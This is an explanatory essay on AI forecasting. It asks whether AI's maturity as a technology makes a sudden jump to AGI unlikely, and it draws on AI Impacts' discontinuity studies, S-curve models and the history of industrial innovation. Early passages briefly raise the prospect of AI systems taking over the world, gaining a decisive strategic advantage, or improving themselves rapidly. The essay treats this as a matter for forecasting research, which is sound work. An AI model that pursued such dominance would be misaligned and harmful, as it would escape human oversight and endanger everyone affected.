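# Whether AI's maturity as a technology makes a sudden breakthrough less likely

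## The argument from maturity and the reply to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Forecasters disagree about whether it will arrive through many small improvements or through a jump, meaning a single advance that puts performance far above the past trend. Proponents of the maturity argument say that technologies tend to advance in jumps when they are new and gradually once they are established. They conclude that AGI probably will not arrive through a jump, because AI is already established or soon will be. Opponents reply that AGI may depend on a few key innovations that nobody has made yet, meaning new ideas without which it would not work at all. If they are right, AGI will be at the start of its own development, however old the rest of AI is by then.

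The dispute is part of an older one about whether AI will change the world gradually. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, in front of thousands of blog readers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson argued that AI would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next, from gears to steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change. Ten years later Katja Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, complained that the debate had changed few minds and announced a written collection of the reasons to expect a jump near AGI. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an essay on the subject, *Takeoff Speeds*, at the same time.

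Grace began by asking whether advanced AI would let a small group of people, or AI systems themselves, take over the world. She thought a takeover was possible without a step change in anything, but less likely. Her collection became a web page published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* links jumps to two outcomes in particular. One is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can dominate everyone else. The other is a single important deployment event, when somebody first puts a system to use and a great deal depends on that moment. Both arguably require a large jump, so the case for planning around them depends on how likely a jump is.

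On AI Impacts' account, copying can amplify a jump in AI capability but does not create one. Software is easy to copy, so a developer with one AGI could soon run a great many. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player, which may spread to millions of machines but changes little because it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Similarly, an AGI slightly better than earlier systems would have rivals that were nearly as capable, and people would already have had the chance to study its predecessors' faults. An AGI far better than everything before it would be just as easy to copy but would have no comparable rivals.

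### The argument in premises

The maturity argument relies on a pattern seen in aircraft. The steps that led to the first aeroplane able to fly more than a few kilometres were abrupt, whereas airliners today improve only modestly from year to year. (Whether early aircraft are a fair analogy for AGI is disputed.) Someone who thinks AI is maturing will say that it has already been through its abrupt phase. Its first key steps then came decades ago, with ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move, and backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network to reduce the network's errors. On this view, what remains is to improve a technology that already works, and a great many people will try hard for even tiny gains.

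Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The early key innovations of a technology bring jumps, and later improvements to it, once it is mature, are small.
2. AI is a mature technology, or will be one when AGI arrives.
3. AGI will come as an improvement of that same technology.

Therefore the arrival of AGI is unlikely to be a jump.

Premise 1 is a generalisation from history that allows for exceptions, so the conclusion is only that a jump to AGI is "unlikely". How unlikely depends on how rare large jumps have been in mature technologies. If they almost never happen, a jump to AGI is improbable. If they are just less common than in young technologies, it follows only that a jump to AGI is less probable than it would have been in a young field, and it could still be quite probable.

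Premise 2 concerns AI's maturity when AGI arrives. AI could be unsettled today and mature by then, or the reverse if a new approach replaced the present one. Premise 3 is needed because the maturity of one technology is weak evidence about another. Centuries of refinement in sailing ships, for example, did not determine how abruptly the first steamships would improve on them.

The argument is easiest to see if AGI needs no new idea. Most current AI rests on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Suppose developers could reach AGI simply by giving a deep learning model more data and computing power, which is known as scaling. A jump would then need a cause other than a discovery, such as big technology companies suddenly deciding to spend heavily on scaling. But if scaling were so profitable, it is unclear why they would not have done it earlier.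 AI Impacts gives a similar answer to the suggestion that extra hardware might bring outsized gains. If hardware were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would probably already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability.

AI Impacts itself doubts that AGI will be a jump, but for a reason that does not depend on maturity. It judges that large jumps are extremely rare across technologies in general, and it finds none of the reasons it reviews for treating AGI as an exception convincing, though it calls the question open. Refuting the maturity argument therefore removes one reason to expect gradual progress but does not show that a jump is likely.

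### Three ways to resist it

An opponent can deny any one of the premises, and it makes a difference which.

Denying premise 1 means claiming that jumps also come late. Sood, writing on the theory of disruptive innovation, reports that most technologies improve sporadically, with long periods of no improvement followed by spurts of large ones. In his example, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and lost their technical lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost two decades, a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again. A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* looked at 50 technologies and found large jumps to be much more common than the 5% repeatedly mentioned in the discussion. This was an informal exercise on a sample that its compiler thought "random enough", and one of the examples, the printing press, is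 marked as probably wrong.

A more theoretical version of this denial is that a field can attract money and talent for a long time and still miss a simple idea, because an idea can be simpler than the methods in use and yet very hard to think of. Relativity may be an example, since it came when physics was already old. If AI has overlooked an idea of this kind, the field's maturity does little to make a sudden breakthrough less likely.

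An opponent of premise 2 can deny that AI is mature without disputing the history. AI research dates from the 1950s and now attracts enormous investment, which suggests maturity, but the large language models at its centre, which are trained on huge quantities of text, are only a few years old, and their developers might yet replace the design. On this view, AGI could well be an improvement to existing AI, but AI would still be in the early period when large improvements are common. A record of smooth progress would not fully answer this objection, because researchers' incentives may explain some of the smoothness in scores on standard tests.

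The late-innovation reply is an objection to premise 3. Its proponents can accept that mature technologies improve in small steps, and even that AI is mature, because they think AGI will depend on a few key innovations still to come and so begin a new line of development rather than extend existing AI. The steps that correspond to the first aeroplanes would then happen shortly before AGI, not in the days of alpha-beta pruning. Proponents usually picture general intelligence as a distinct thing that people can invent at a particular time, rather than a level that many separate skills reach one after another.

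AI Impacts discusses an argument similar to the reply, which it calls "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, people may discover it in very few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step may bring enormous progress. Some people suspect that intelligence is like this, partly because evolution produced it relatively quickly and because the mental moves needed to play Go may be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. But the idea that intelligence is simple can support either side. If nobody has found the algorithm yet, its discovery might well be a jump, but if deep learning already is the algorithm, what remains is probably assembling enough hardware, which people have traditionally expected to bring continuous progress. AI Impacts is unpersuaded by the argument for a jump, because society has invented many simple things before and large jumps have remained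 rare.

A second, related argument is that new kinds of thing sometimes "start high". AI Impacts observes that the first aeroplane was already forty feet wide, and that nobody had first built flying machines slightly larger than an albatross. Perhaps the first AGI will likewise start with a high level of some ability that no earlier machine had. AI Impacts answers that people don't much care about wingspan. When a quality does matter, people have usually been pursuing the same end by other means, and their success can be tracked with a broader measure. If an AGI with a new trait revolutionised the economy, it would also cause a jump in a familiar measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and history seems to contain few jumps in measures like that.

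The late-innovation reply has its own difficulty, because it is unclear when a new approach counts as a new technology. MuZero, a 2019 program that taught itself to play games, and today's language models are both products of machine learning. Some people in the field see the move from one to the other as continuous development within a single paradigm. Others find that description baffling because the two kinds of system work so differently. Someone who defines a technology broadly will find premise 3 almost impossible to deny, but under a narrow definition it could turn out false even if nothing dramatic happened.

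The reply also relies on part of premise 1, the claim that early key innovations bring jumps. Without that claim, AGI could start a new line of development gradually, with a weak first version followed by slightly better ones. Evidence that technologies usually start this way would therefore weaken the reply, though it would also count against premise 1 as stated. AI Impacts knew of no general trend for technologies that later become very important to cause larger jumps when they first appear, but it had not specifically looked for one.

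### A jump to AGI and fast progress after it

The maturity argument concerns only the step up to AGI and leaves open how fast AI improves afterwards. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two hypotheses that people often conflate: the "sudden emergence" of AGI, and an "explosive aftermath" in which the abilities of AGI systems grow very quickly once they exist. Either could be true without the other. The first AGI might be far more capable than its predecessors but hard to improve, or it might be barely more capable but lead to systems that improve rapidly.

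The usual mechanism for a rapid climb is a feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, making the next improvement easier and so quicker. AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a jump, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before, although to humans the effect could be much the same. Suppose a system has ten successors, each 20% better on some measure than the last. The tenth is about six times as good as the original. That gain takes ten years if each improvement takes a year, and ten months if each takes a month. The second case is far more alarming, even though each system is still only 20% better than the one before.

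In a reply reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace explains that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than a previous system. In her view, a sudden gain partway through training matters only if the finished system turns out much better than the last one.

Christiano's essay, which Yudkowsky quotes in their exchange, also places the main disagreement before a superintelligent AI exists, rather than after. However, the feedback loop could begin before AGI, when AI systems reach human level at some tasks, including AI development. AI Impacts notes that this may happen well before anyone recognises AI as human-level in general. AGI could then arrive by small steps, as the maturity argument predicts, but the steps could follow one another so quickly that people would have little time to respond to any of them.

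## What counts as a discontinuous advance

Whether technologies advance in jumps when they are young depends on what counts as a jump. In ordinary speech, almost any famous invention qualifies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) more strictly defines a jump, or discontinuity, as an advance far above the past trend, and measures its size by how many years ahead of that trend it came.

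AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. It works out how long the old trend would have taken to produce the new gain, then subtracts the time that actually passed:

Size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only 5 years have passed, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts reports only advances that came at least ten years early. It calls those under a hundred years moderate and the rest large. These thresholds are conventions, and an advance nine years early is hardly different in kind from one eleven years early.

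Because of the subtraction, a gain that only returns a technology to its old trend does not count as a discontinuous advance. If the measure in the example had stood still for a century and then gained 200 units overnight, the size of the discontinuity would be 100 − 100 = 0 years. Some of the spurts of improvement that Sood describes may therefore be discontinuous, but others may only be catch-up.

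A departure from a trend also means little if the trend was unclear. A researcher at AI Impacts judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and the group calls those that did "robust". Two eighteenth-century cotton gins, machines that remove the seeds from cotton, each appear to have come more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts warns that this could easily reflect ignorance of other early machines. The researcher didn't use a statistical test to judge robustness, so careful people could disagree about individual cases.

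### Choosing a trend line and a measure

Judging whether an advance is discontinuous requires an estimate of the past rate of progress. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is either linear, rising by the same amount each year, or exponential, rising by the same percentage, unless the data very clearly show otherwise. It does not usually search for a curve that fits better. It needs at least two earlier data points, and if progress seems to have sped up, it generally waits for two jumps in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend.

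These choices can matter a great deal, as with the SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858 about six times larger by volume than any other ship at the time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) lacked a long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This is a reasonable substitute, because three years earlier the largest ship of any kind was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. If warships were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in displacement, a ship's weight.

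However, the growth in warship size also looks like a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case about 1869. On a hyperbolic trend, the Great Eastern came only 11 years early in tonnage, or 13 in displacement. The tonnage figure could not have been higher, because the curve implied ships of any size within 11 years. The results for the warships themselves depend just as much on the choice of trend. Eleven of them count as jumps in tonnage under the usual assumptions, but none do under the hyperbola. HMS Warrior, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, goes from 77 years early to nine.

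The hyperbola is not enough to explain the jump away, because it predicted infinitely large ships, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, has the impression that not much happened for a while after the predicted date. The exponential trend also predicted badly. It implied that ships would not normally reach the Great Eastern's tonnage until the twenty-third century, but a longer ship appeared in 1899 and one with a larger gross tonnage in 1901. The size of a jump is therefore a poor guide to how long a record will last. It measures how far an advance departed from a particular extrapolation of the data available at the time. Someone free to choose any curve afterwards could make most jumps disappear, which is a good reason to choose a few simple curves beforehand, even though they will misdescribe some technologies.

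Whether an advance looks discontinuous also depends on the measure. A ship with six times the volume of another and the same proportions is only about 1.8 times as long, so the Great Eastern looks less extraordinary by length than by tonnage. One contributor to *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* thought the MOSFET, a type of transistor that dates from 1959, was probably a big jump because it was the first transistor that engineers could use to make integrated circuits. Another replied that people plausibly care about how many computations they can buy for a dollar, and that this measure kept improving at practically the same rate when the MOSFET arrived.

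Anyone who looks hard enough can find a measure that jumps, so AI Impacts tries to avoid measures that hardly anyone cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and measures designed to contain a jump.

### First moves from zero

The formula doesn't work for the first advance on a measure, because past progress per year is zero and the advance therefore represents infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts gives the example of Xootr scooters, whose number presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. Every measure that rises from zero has a moment like this, so AI Impacts deals with such moments separately and counts only jumps in trends already under way.

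This exclusion matters because many first key innovations are moves from zero. The first aeroplane flight, for example, raised the record distance for aeroplanes from zero metres. Proponents of the maturity argument have such moments in mind when they say that young technologies advance abruptly, but AI Impacts' definition excludes them. A count based on that definition might therefore include few jumps early in a technology's life simply because the first step is left out.

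Researchers can still test whether early innovations bring jumps by using a broad measure, such as the time needed to cross the Atlantic, on which ships had a long record before aircraft could compete. If a new kind of device never puts such a measure far ahead of its trend, its invention was a jump only in the trivial sense that the device had not existed before. In that sense, the number of AGI systems will jump from zero to one when somebody builds the first, even if AI progress until then is perfectly smooth.

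### Why slow trends make jumps look larger

Measuring jumps in years also has an awkward effect on comparisons between young and mature technologies. Suppose engineers improve a product by 10%. If the product had been improving by 10% a year, they have made one year of progress. If it had been improving by 1% a year, the same step is worth about 9.6 years, because growth of 1% a year takes that long to add up to 10%. For an exponential trend, the years of progress in a step are:

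Years of progress = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

With a growth rate of 1%, this gives ln(1.1) ÷ ln(1.01), or about 9.6. The table shows the formula's results for three growth rates, before subtracting any time since the last value.

| Past growth per year | Worth of a 10% improvement | Improvement needed for 10 years of progress | Improvement needed for 100 years of progress |
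|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 years | 1.1 times the old value | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.6 times | about 13,800 times |
| 100% (doubling) | about 7 weeks | about 1,000 times | about 10³⁰ times |

Because a discontinuity is measured in years of progress at the previous rate, the same improvement counts for more when the trend has been growing slowly. A product nearly three times as good as the last one is a large jump if the trend rises 1% a year, but one five hundred times as good would not reach the ten-year threshold if the trend doubles every year. The Great Eastern owes much of its 416-year score to slow earlier growth. It had about six times the tonnage of the largest earlier warship, and its score implies that record tonnage had been growing by only about 0.4% a year. If tonnage had been growing by 5% a year, the same ship would have come about 31 years early.

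The claim that mature technologies improve in small steps is therefore ambiguous. Someone who says that airliners improve only modestly is probably thinking of percentages, but in a field that has slowed down, a modest percentage improvement can equal many years of progress. To be small in AI Impacts' sense, late advances must be small even compared with the slow trend of their time. That is a stronger claim, and it does not follow from slowing progress.

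Whether to measure an advance by the gap in ability or by years of progress depends on the worry about AGI. If the worry is that one developer's system will overpower all the others, the gap in ability matters, and a system 10% better than its rivals may not be very threatening even if they need ten years to catch up. If the worry is that people will have less time to prepare than they expected from the trend, it is natural to measure the advance in years.

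Counts of jumps favour the later life of a technology because they omit first moves from zero and give extra weight to steps in slow trends. Early records also tend to be sparse, which makes it harder for an early jump to qualify as robust. This bias somewhat weakens a finding that jumps often come late as evidence against the maturity argument, and strengthens a finding that they come early as evidence for it.

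### Changes of rate, fast growth and surprises

A jump is different from a change of rate, which is a lasting bend in a trend. Land speed records show that a trend can bend sharply without a jump of ten years. According to AI Impacts, they had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, and shortly after the first jet-propelled vehicle they began to rise by 164. The new records came so close together, though, that none of them was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through the whole history. (If one treats the history as several separate lines, four moderate jumps appear.)

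A jump and a change in the rate of progress can also happen at the same time. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance, usually only when they are extremely cold. In 1987 a new superconductor worked at a temperature so much higher than earlier ones did that AI Impacts measures the jump as 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace thinks the new technology brought a new rate of progress more than a jump.

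The distinction between a jump and a faster rate of progress depends partly on how often somebody takes a measurement. If a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year starts to rise by 20, after one year it has gained ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. It is then nine years ahead, which falls short of the threshold. If nobody takes a reading until the fifth year, the gain is 100 units, or fifty years of the old progress, and the same change in rate appears as a jump of 45 years. Grace acknowledges a version of this problem in the altitude records. Some pellets sent into space in 1957 kept moving away from the Earth, and AI Impacts somewhat arbitrarily used their altitude after one day. Strictly speaking, every gain in altitude is continuous, so a jump is a large gain within some chosen period.

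Fast growth need not involve any jumps either. If a measure has always doubled every year, each new value arrives exactly on time.

An advance can surprise people without being discontinuous. One critic of this line of research considers the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for thinking about AI, because with enough hindsight and historical records, someone can usually find a measure that rose smoothly. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, yet the pandemic hardly felt gradual. Progress in large ships may have looked continuous to shipbuilders but not to the Aztecs. The critic would rather ask whether the effects were abrupt for other large groups and for how they make decisions.

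This is a fair warning against inferring from a smooth trend that governments or the public will see AGI coming. A few specialists may watch a number rise for years without anyone else noticing, or without knowing themselves what it will lead to. But the definition is still relevant to whether the first AGI will have close rivals, because that doesn't depend on whether outsiders were paying attention. A jump also doesn't have to surprise everyone, as the Great Eastern was a jump in ship size even though its builders knew how big it would be.

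### Scores without natural units

All these calculations assume that equal differences on a measure represent equal differences in the thing being measured. This is plausible for the length of ships and bridges, since the hundredth metre is as long as the first. It is much less plausible for the tests that developers use to compare AI systems, where the score is typically the percentage of questions answered correctly. Whoever writes a test decides how many questions to include at each level of difficulty, and that choice can make steady progress look like a jump or hide a real one.

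Suppose the best score on a 100-question test has been rising by 5 points a year. A new system then acquires a single skill that 60 of the questions require, and the best score goes from 20 to 80 within a year. By the formula, the system came 60 ÷ 5 − 1 = 11 years early. If only 10 questions had required that skill, the score would have gone from 20 to 30, and the same system with the same abilities would have come one year early. A test can also miss a real jump if none of its questions need the new ability or if earlier systems already scored close to 100%.

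Even with the questions fixed, whether an advance counts as discontinuous can depend on the scale. Suppose the share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 26% over two years and then to 13% a year later. Measured in percentage points, the last result came 5.5 years ahead of the trend. It came about 8.7 years early if the trend is a constant percentage reduction in the error rate, and 14 years early if the scale is the average number of answers per mistake, the inverse of the error rate. Only the 14-year figure exceeds the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts guarded against this problem when it examined AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in a 2012 image-recognition contest, by checking the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse. It found no jump of more than ten years on any of them, though it had only two years of earlier contest results to set the trend.

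Some measures of AI progress, such as the cost of having a system do a piece of work or the length of the tasks it can complete, have more natural units. They are harder to collect than test scores, but an extra dollar or hour at least means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

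## What makes a technology mature

Premise 1 contrasts early innovations with improvements to a mature technology, so anyone who uses it needs a way to tell which technologies are mature. People generally judge maturity by one or more of the signs in the table.

| Mark | Meaning | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The technology has existed for a long time | Years since the first working version or the first sale |
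| Accumulated research effort | Many people have already tried to improve it | Total research spending, or total years of researchers' work |
| Settled design | Producers have converged on one basic design, called a dominant design | Share of products that use that design |
| Slowing improvement | Performance grows less quickly than it used to | Recent growth rate compared with earlier ones |
| Closeness to a physical limit | The laws of physics leave little room for improvement | Best performance so far as a share of the theoretical maximum |

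These marks tend to go together, because an old technology has usually had more research and more time to settle on a design. But age depends on what counts as the same technology. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, date the galvanic cell, the ordinary kind of battery, to 1780. So a lithium-ion battery could be a late product of a technology more than two centuries old, or an early product of a new one. Physical limits raise a similar question, because a limit often applies to one kind of device but not to its rivals. An incandescent lamp wastes most of its energy as heat because it has to be hot to give light, whereas a light-emitting diode (LED) does not have to be hot.

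### When the marks disagree

Semiconductors began to show some of these signs of maturity while they were still improving very fast. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* cites a study by John Tilton that identified 13 major semiconductor product innovations between 1950 and 1968. Eight of them came in the first seven years, which accounted for less than 5% of the industry's sales over the whole period. Major new products appeared about once a year at first, then less than once every two years. Utterback adds that after 1968 they became rarer still and companies competed more on cost and manufacturing.

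However, this was also the period of Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, suggested that the density of integrated circuits doubled every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Even the slower rate multiplies density by 32 in a decade. Sood and colleagues warn that Moore's law does not hold for technologies in general, but note that many processors and memory chips seem to have followed a version of it.

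Airliners had a settled design when they were still quite new. The Douglas DC-3, a propeller airliner of 1936, could carry passengers a long way quickly and cheaply, though it was neither the largest nor the fastest aircraft of its time. According to Utterback, no major innovation in commercial aircraft design followed until jets arrived in the 1950s. Manufacturers refined the DC-3's design and cut the cost of carrying a passenger one mile by another 50%.

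By the 1940s the airliner was mature in its design, but powered flight had begun only in 1903, and aircraft were far from any limit on how fast they could fly. Their speed was limited by propellers, which lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Airliners still show mixed signs of maturity today. Nearly all of them share one basic layout and cruise no faster than the jets of the 1960s, but they burn much less fuel per passenger, so whether improvement has slowed depends on whether one measures speed or fuel.

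Older technologies do not always improve more slowly than younger ones. In Sood and colleagues' data, magnetic storage, which dates from 1937, typically improved by about 42% at a time, with 15 months between improvements. The flow cell, a type of battery that dates from 1980, typically improved by about 35% at a time, with more than seven years between improvements.

When the marks of maturity conflict, asking whether a technology is mature overall is not much use. Anyone who argues that a mature technology will advance in small steps has to say which mark makes the steps small, and why. For example, a physical limit restricts future progress directly, but age can matter only through something that tends to come with it.

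### How the argument can become circular

If "mature" means "improving in small steps", premise 1 is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. To know whether AI will be mature when AGI arrives, we would already have to know whether AGI will be a large step.

A less obvious version of the same mistake is to reclassify a technology after it has jumped. When jets appeared, a defender of premise 1 could have said that airliners had not been mature after all, or that the jet was a new technology. Either reply might be reasonable in a particular case. But if defenders can give one of these replies after every late jump, no late jump can count as evidence against the premise.

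To avoid this, a forecaster needs signs of maturity that can be observed without knowing how large the technology's advances are. Age and research effort are two such signs. A settled design is another if the forecaster identifies it by counting the designs on sale, rather than inferring it from a lack of major innovations. The two kinds of sign are easy to confuse in Utterback's account, because he lists incremental innovation among the features of an industry's last phase, along with others such as standardised products and price competition.

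Slowing improvement is a more problematic sign of maturity because it is almost the same as small steps, since a decade's progress is the sum of its steps. The two can differ, because a slow average could include one large step after a long period without any. A forecaster can still use slowing improvement if they measure it before the step they want to predict.

Being close to a physical limit restricts how much a technology can still improve, regardless of how it got there. A device that has reached 90% of its theoretical maximum can improve by at most about 11%. This is a real prediction because the limit comes from physics, not from the record of past improvements. But an 11% gain could still count as a jump if earlier progress had been slow enough.

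Forecasters also need to recognise a dominant design before its consequences are known. Utterback reports that George White thinks this is possible because such designs usually share certain qualities. For instance, they tend to remove a basic technical constraint without adding strict new ones, and to make improvements in other parts of the product more valuable. If White is wrong and people can recognise a dominant design only in hindsight, this mark of maturity can help to organise history but not to forecast AI.

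### The S-curve

The best-known account of how technologies mature is the S-curve, which Richard Foster set out in a 1986 book on innovation. According to this theory, a graph of a technology's best performance over time looks like a stretched S. Progress is slow at first because engineers are still working out how to make the technology function. It speeds up once they have solved the early problems and the technology attracts more researchers and money. Eventually it slows again, either because the technology is approaching a limit or because companies have started investing in an alternative.

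A common formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

Performance = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the limit, t is the year, m is the year in which performance reaches half the limit, and k sets the speed. At any moment, performance P is rising at a yearly rate of:

k × P × (1 − P ÷ L)

Suppose the limit is 100 and k is 0.2. When performance is 10, it rises by 1.8 units a year, or 18%. At 50 it rises by 5 units, or 10%, and at 90 it rises by 1.8 units again, which is now only 2%. The yearly gain in units is largest in the middle of the technology's life, but the percentage gain is largest at the start and shrinks from then on.

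The S-curve therefore supports only part of premise 1. It implies that late improvements are small, but also that the earliest ones are small in absolute terms. The curve is also smooth, so someone who expects young technologies to advance in jumps needs a different theory of early progress.

It is also hard to tell from the curve how mature a technology is. Well before the midpoint, a logistic curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, and very different limits fit the data about equally well. A forecaster can be confident of the limit only if they know it from physics or progress has already slowed a good deal.

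### From many designs to one

In a 1978 article in the magazine Technology Review, William Abernathy and James Utterback explained a technology's maturity by changes in what companies try to improve. The magazine's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010) describes their model as still in use.

In the model's first phase, called the fluid phase, companies do not yet know exactly what customers want from a product. They try many designs, often make major changes, and build products with general-purpose machines and skilled workers. The products may be crude, expensive and unreliable, but they do something that a few customers value highly.

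In the second phase, sales grow and at least one design becomes stable enough to produce in large numbers. The most important innovations are in manufacturing. The third phase begins when one design becomes dominant. Companies then compete mainly on price and use expensive machinery built for that product. Even a small change to the product may require changes throughout the factory, so most innovations in both the product and the manufacturing process are incremental.

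Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, likewise describes a variety of designs giving way to a standard, after which the kind of innovation changes. But a design can be settled in one respect and open in others. After the petrol engine became the standard in cars, engineers still had to choose how to arrange the cylinders, how to deliver the fuel and which materials to use.

Utterback illustrates the model with several industries. Between 1905 and 1909 Ford developed and sold five engines, with two to six cylinders. It then settled on the Model T and made about 15 million engines of that design, without any fundamental innovation in the product over the next 15 years. The major innovations in light bulbs were in place by 1909. By 1955 the price of a 60-watt bulb had fallen from $1.60 to $0.20, its light output had risen by 175%, and the labour needed to make it had dropped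 from 3 minutes to 0.18 minutes.

The light bulb shows how much incremental improvement can add up to. Its output rose by 175% between 1909 and 1955, nearly tripling, though the average gain was only about 2.2% a year. However, figures for those two years don't show how large the individual steps were. Manufacturers might have made dozens of tiny improvements or a handful of substantial ones.

Abernathy and Utterback's work is difficult to use in support of premise 1 more generally, because it mainly concerns how much an innovation changes a product or a factory, and only indirectly how far it raises performance. A minor design change could bring a large gain, and a radical new design could at first perform worse than the old one. They also presented the details of their model as hypotheses, and Utterback acknowledges that the historical data behind it are incomplete. His cases show that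 some industries have followed the pattern, but not what share have.

The number of companies in an industry is another possible sign of a settled design, and it does not depend on step size. Utterback expects this number to peak at about the time a dominant design emerges, after which many companies fail or merge. The number of American carmakers peaked at 75 in 1923, and nearly a third of them left the industry or merged in the next two years. Ford had settled on the Model T well before then, so one company's design may settle long before the industry's does.

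### Repeated breaks and new standards

In Abernathy and Utterback's model, an industry moves from variety to standardisation. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) proposed that this happens repeatedly. In the proposed cycle, a breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which rival designs compete with each other and with the old technology. The competition ends when one design becomes dominant, and companies then improve it incrementally until the next breakthrough.

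"Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs" (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) tested whether industries settle on a single standard, or dominant design, after a breakthrough. It used the histories of cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980, and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. Where patents were not an important factor, a single standard generally followed each breakthrough. Sales always peaked after the dominant design had emerged. The breakthrough itself never became the dominant design, and the designs that did were behind the best technology available at the time.

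The DC-3 similarly became the standard without being the fastest or largest aircraft. A design may therefore become settled only because it was good enough for producers and customers to organise themselves around, even if engineers already know a better one or have yet to find it.

Three industries are a small sample, and two of them make basic materials. Anderson and Tushman also use "discontinuity" to mean a technological breakthrough, whether or not it came a set number of years ahead of a trend. The cycles they describe show that radical innovation can return to an old industry, but some of their breakthroughs may not be jumps in AI Impacts' sense.

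One hypothesis in Anderson and Tushman's "Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs" was that most of a technology's total improvement happens outside the era of incremental change. If so, a technology that has been in that era for a long time has already made most of its gains. The light bulbs Utterback studied look like a counterexample, at least on price, which fell by seven-eighths after the major innovations were in place.

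### Testing the curve against data

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the single S-curve in 2005 and reported long plateaus broken by jumps. In the 2012 paper, they and two colleagues extended this work to 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance on sale each year, measured by the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps. Their data covered 804 years, counting each technology's years separately.

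They then compared several ways of predicting the last five years of data, which ran to 2009. Their own model, Step And Wait, treats performance as flat until it jumps to a new level. It estimates the size of each jump and the wait before it from the technology's own history and the histories of the other technologies.

Without any further information about the technologies, Step And Wait had a median error of 0.20 on the authors' main measure, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for three kinds of S-curve. Simply assuming no improvement at all for five years gave an error of 0.24, which was better than any of the S-curves. When the authors added information such as the number of competing technologies, their model's error fell to 0.13, while none of the S-curves improved. (The advantage was less clear on a percentage measure, where their model then only tied with the best of the others.)

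This is good evidence against the idea that progress is smooth over a few years. It is weaker evidence against the general shape of the S-curve, because a technology could roughly follow an S over a century while moving in steps from one decade to the next. Incandescent lamps in this data set typically improved by about 12% at a time, with almost 20 years between improvements. An observer would have seen no progress in most years, but that would not have meant progress had ended.

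Sood and colleagues also examined whether steps shrink as a technology develops, which bears on premise 1. They conclude that technologies with many previous steps tend to have smaller steps and shorter waits between them, but their evidence for smaller steps is weak. The estimated effect of previous steps on step size was −0.01, with a t-value of −1.3, and researchers usually want a t-value beyond about 2 in either direction before they treat an effect as real. The effect on waiting time was much clearer, at −0.06 with a t-value of −6.4.

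A stronger result is that technologies introduced more recently improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them. This result compares technologies from different periods rather than the early and late life of the same technology, so it doesn't establish that young technologies advance more abruptly. LEDs may have improved faster than incandescent lamps because they were younger, or because researchers in recent decades have had more money and better laboratories.

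The data provide only limited evidence about premise 1. They include any improvement as a step, however small, so most of the steps would not be jumps in AI Impacts' sense. They also cover only products on sale, which leaves out the moment when a technology first worked. The data are therefore better for comparing earlier and later improvements than for testing whether the first key innovation brings a jump.

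### Macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes macroinventions from microinventions. He defines a macroinvention as "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent" (Nuvolari 2026, *Innovation as economic history*). Microinventions are the small steps by which people improve existing techniques and adapt them to new uses. A key innovation is roughly a macroinvention, while the later improvements in premise 1 are mostly microinventions.

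In Mokyr's view, each kind depends on the other. A macroinvention may have little practical use until many microinventions have made it reliable and cheap. Microinventions account for much of the steady growth in productivity, but they eventually run into diminishing returns unless a new macroinvention gives people something new to improve.

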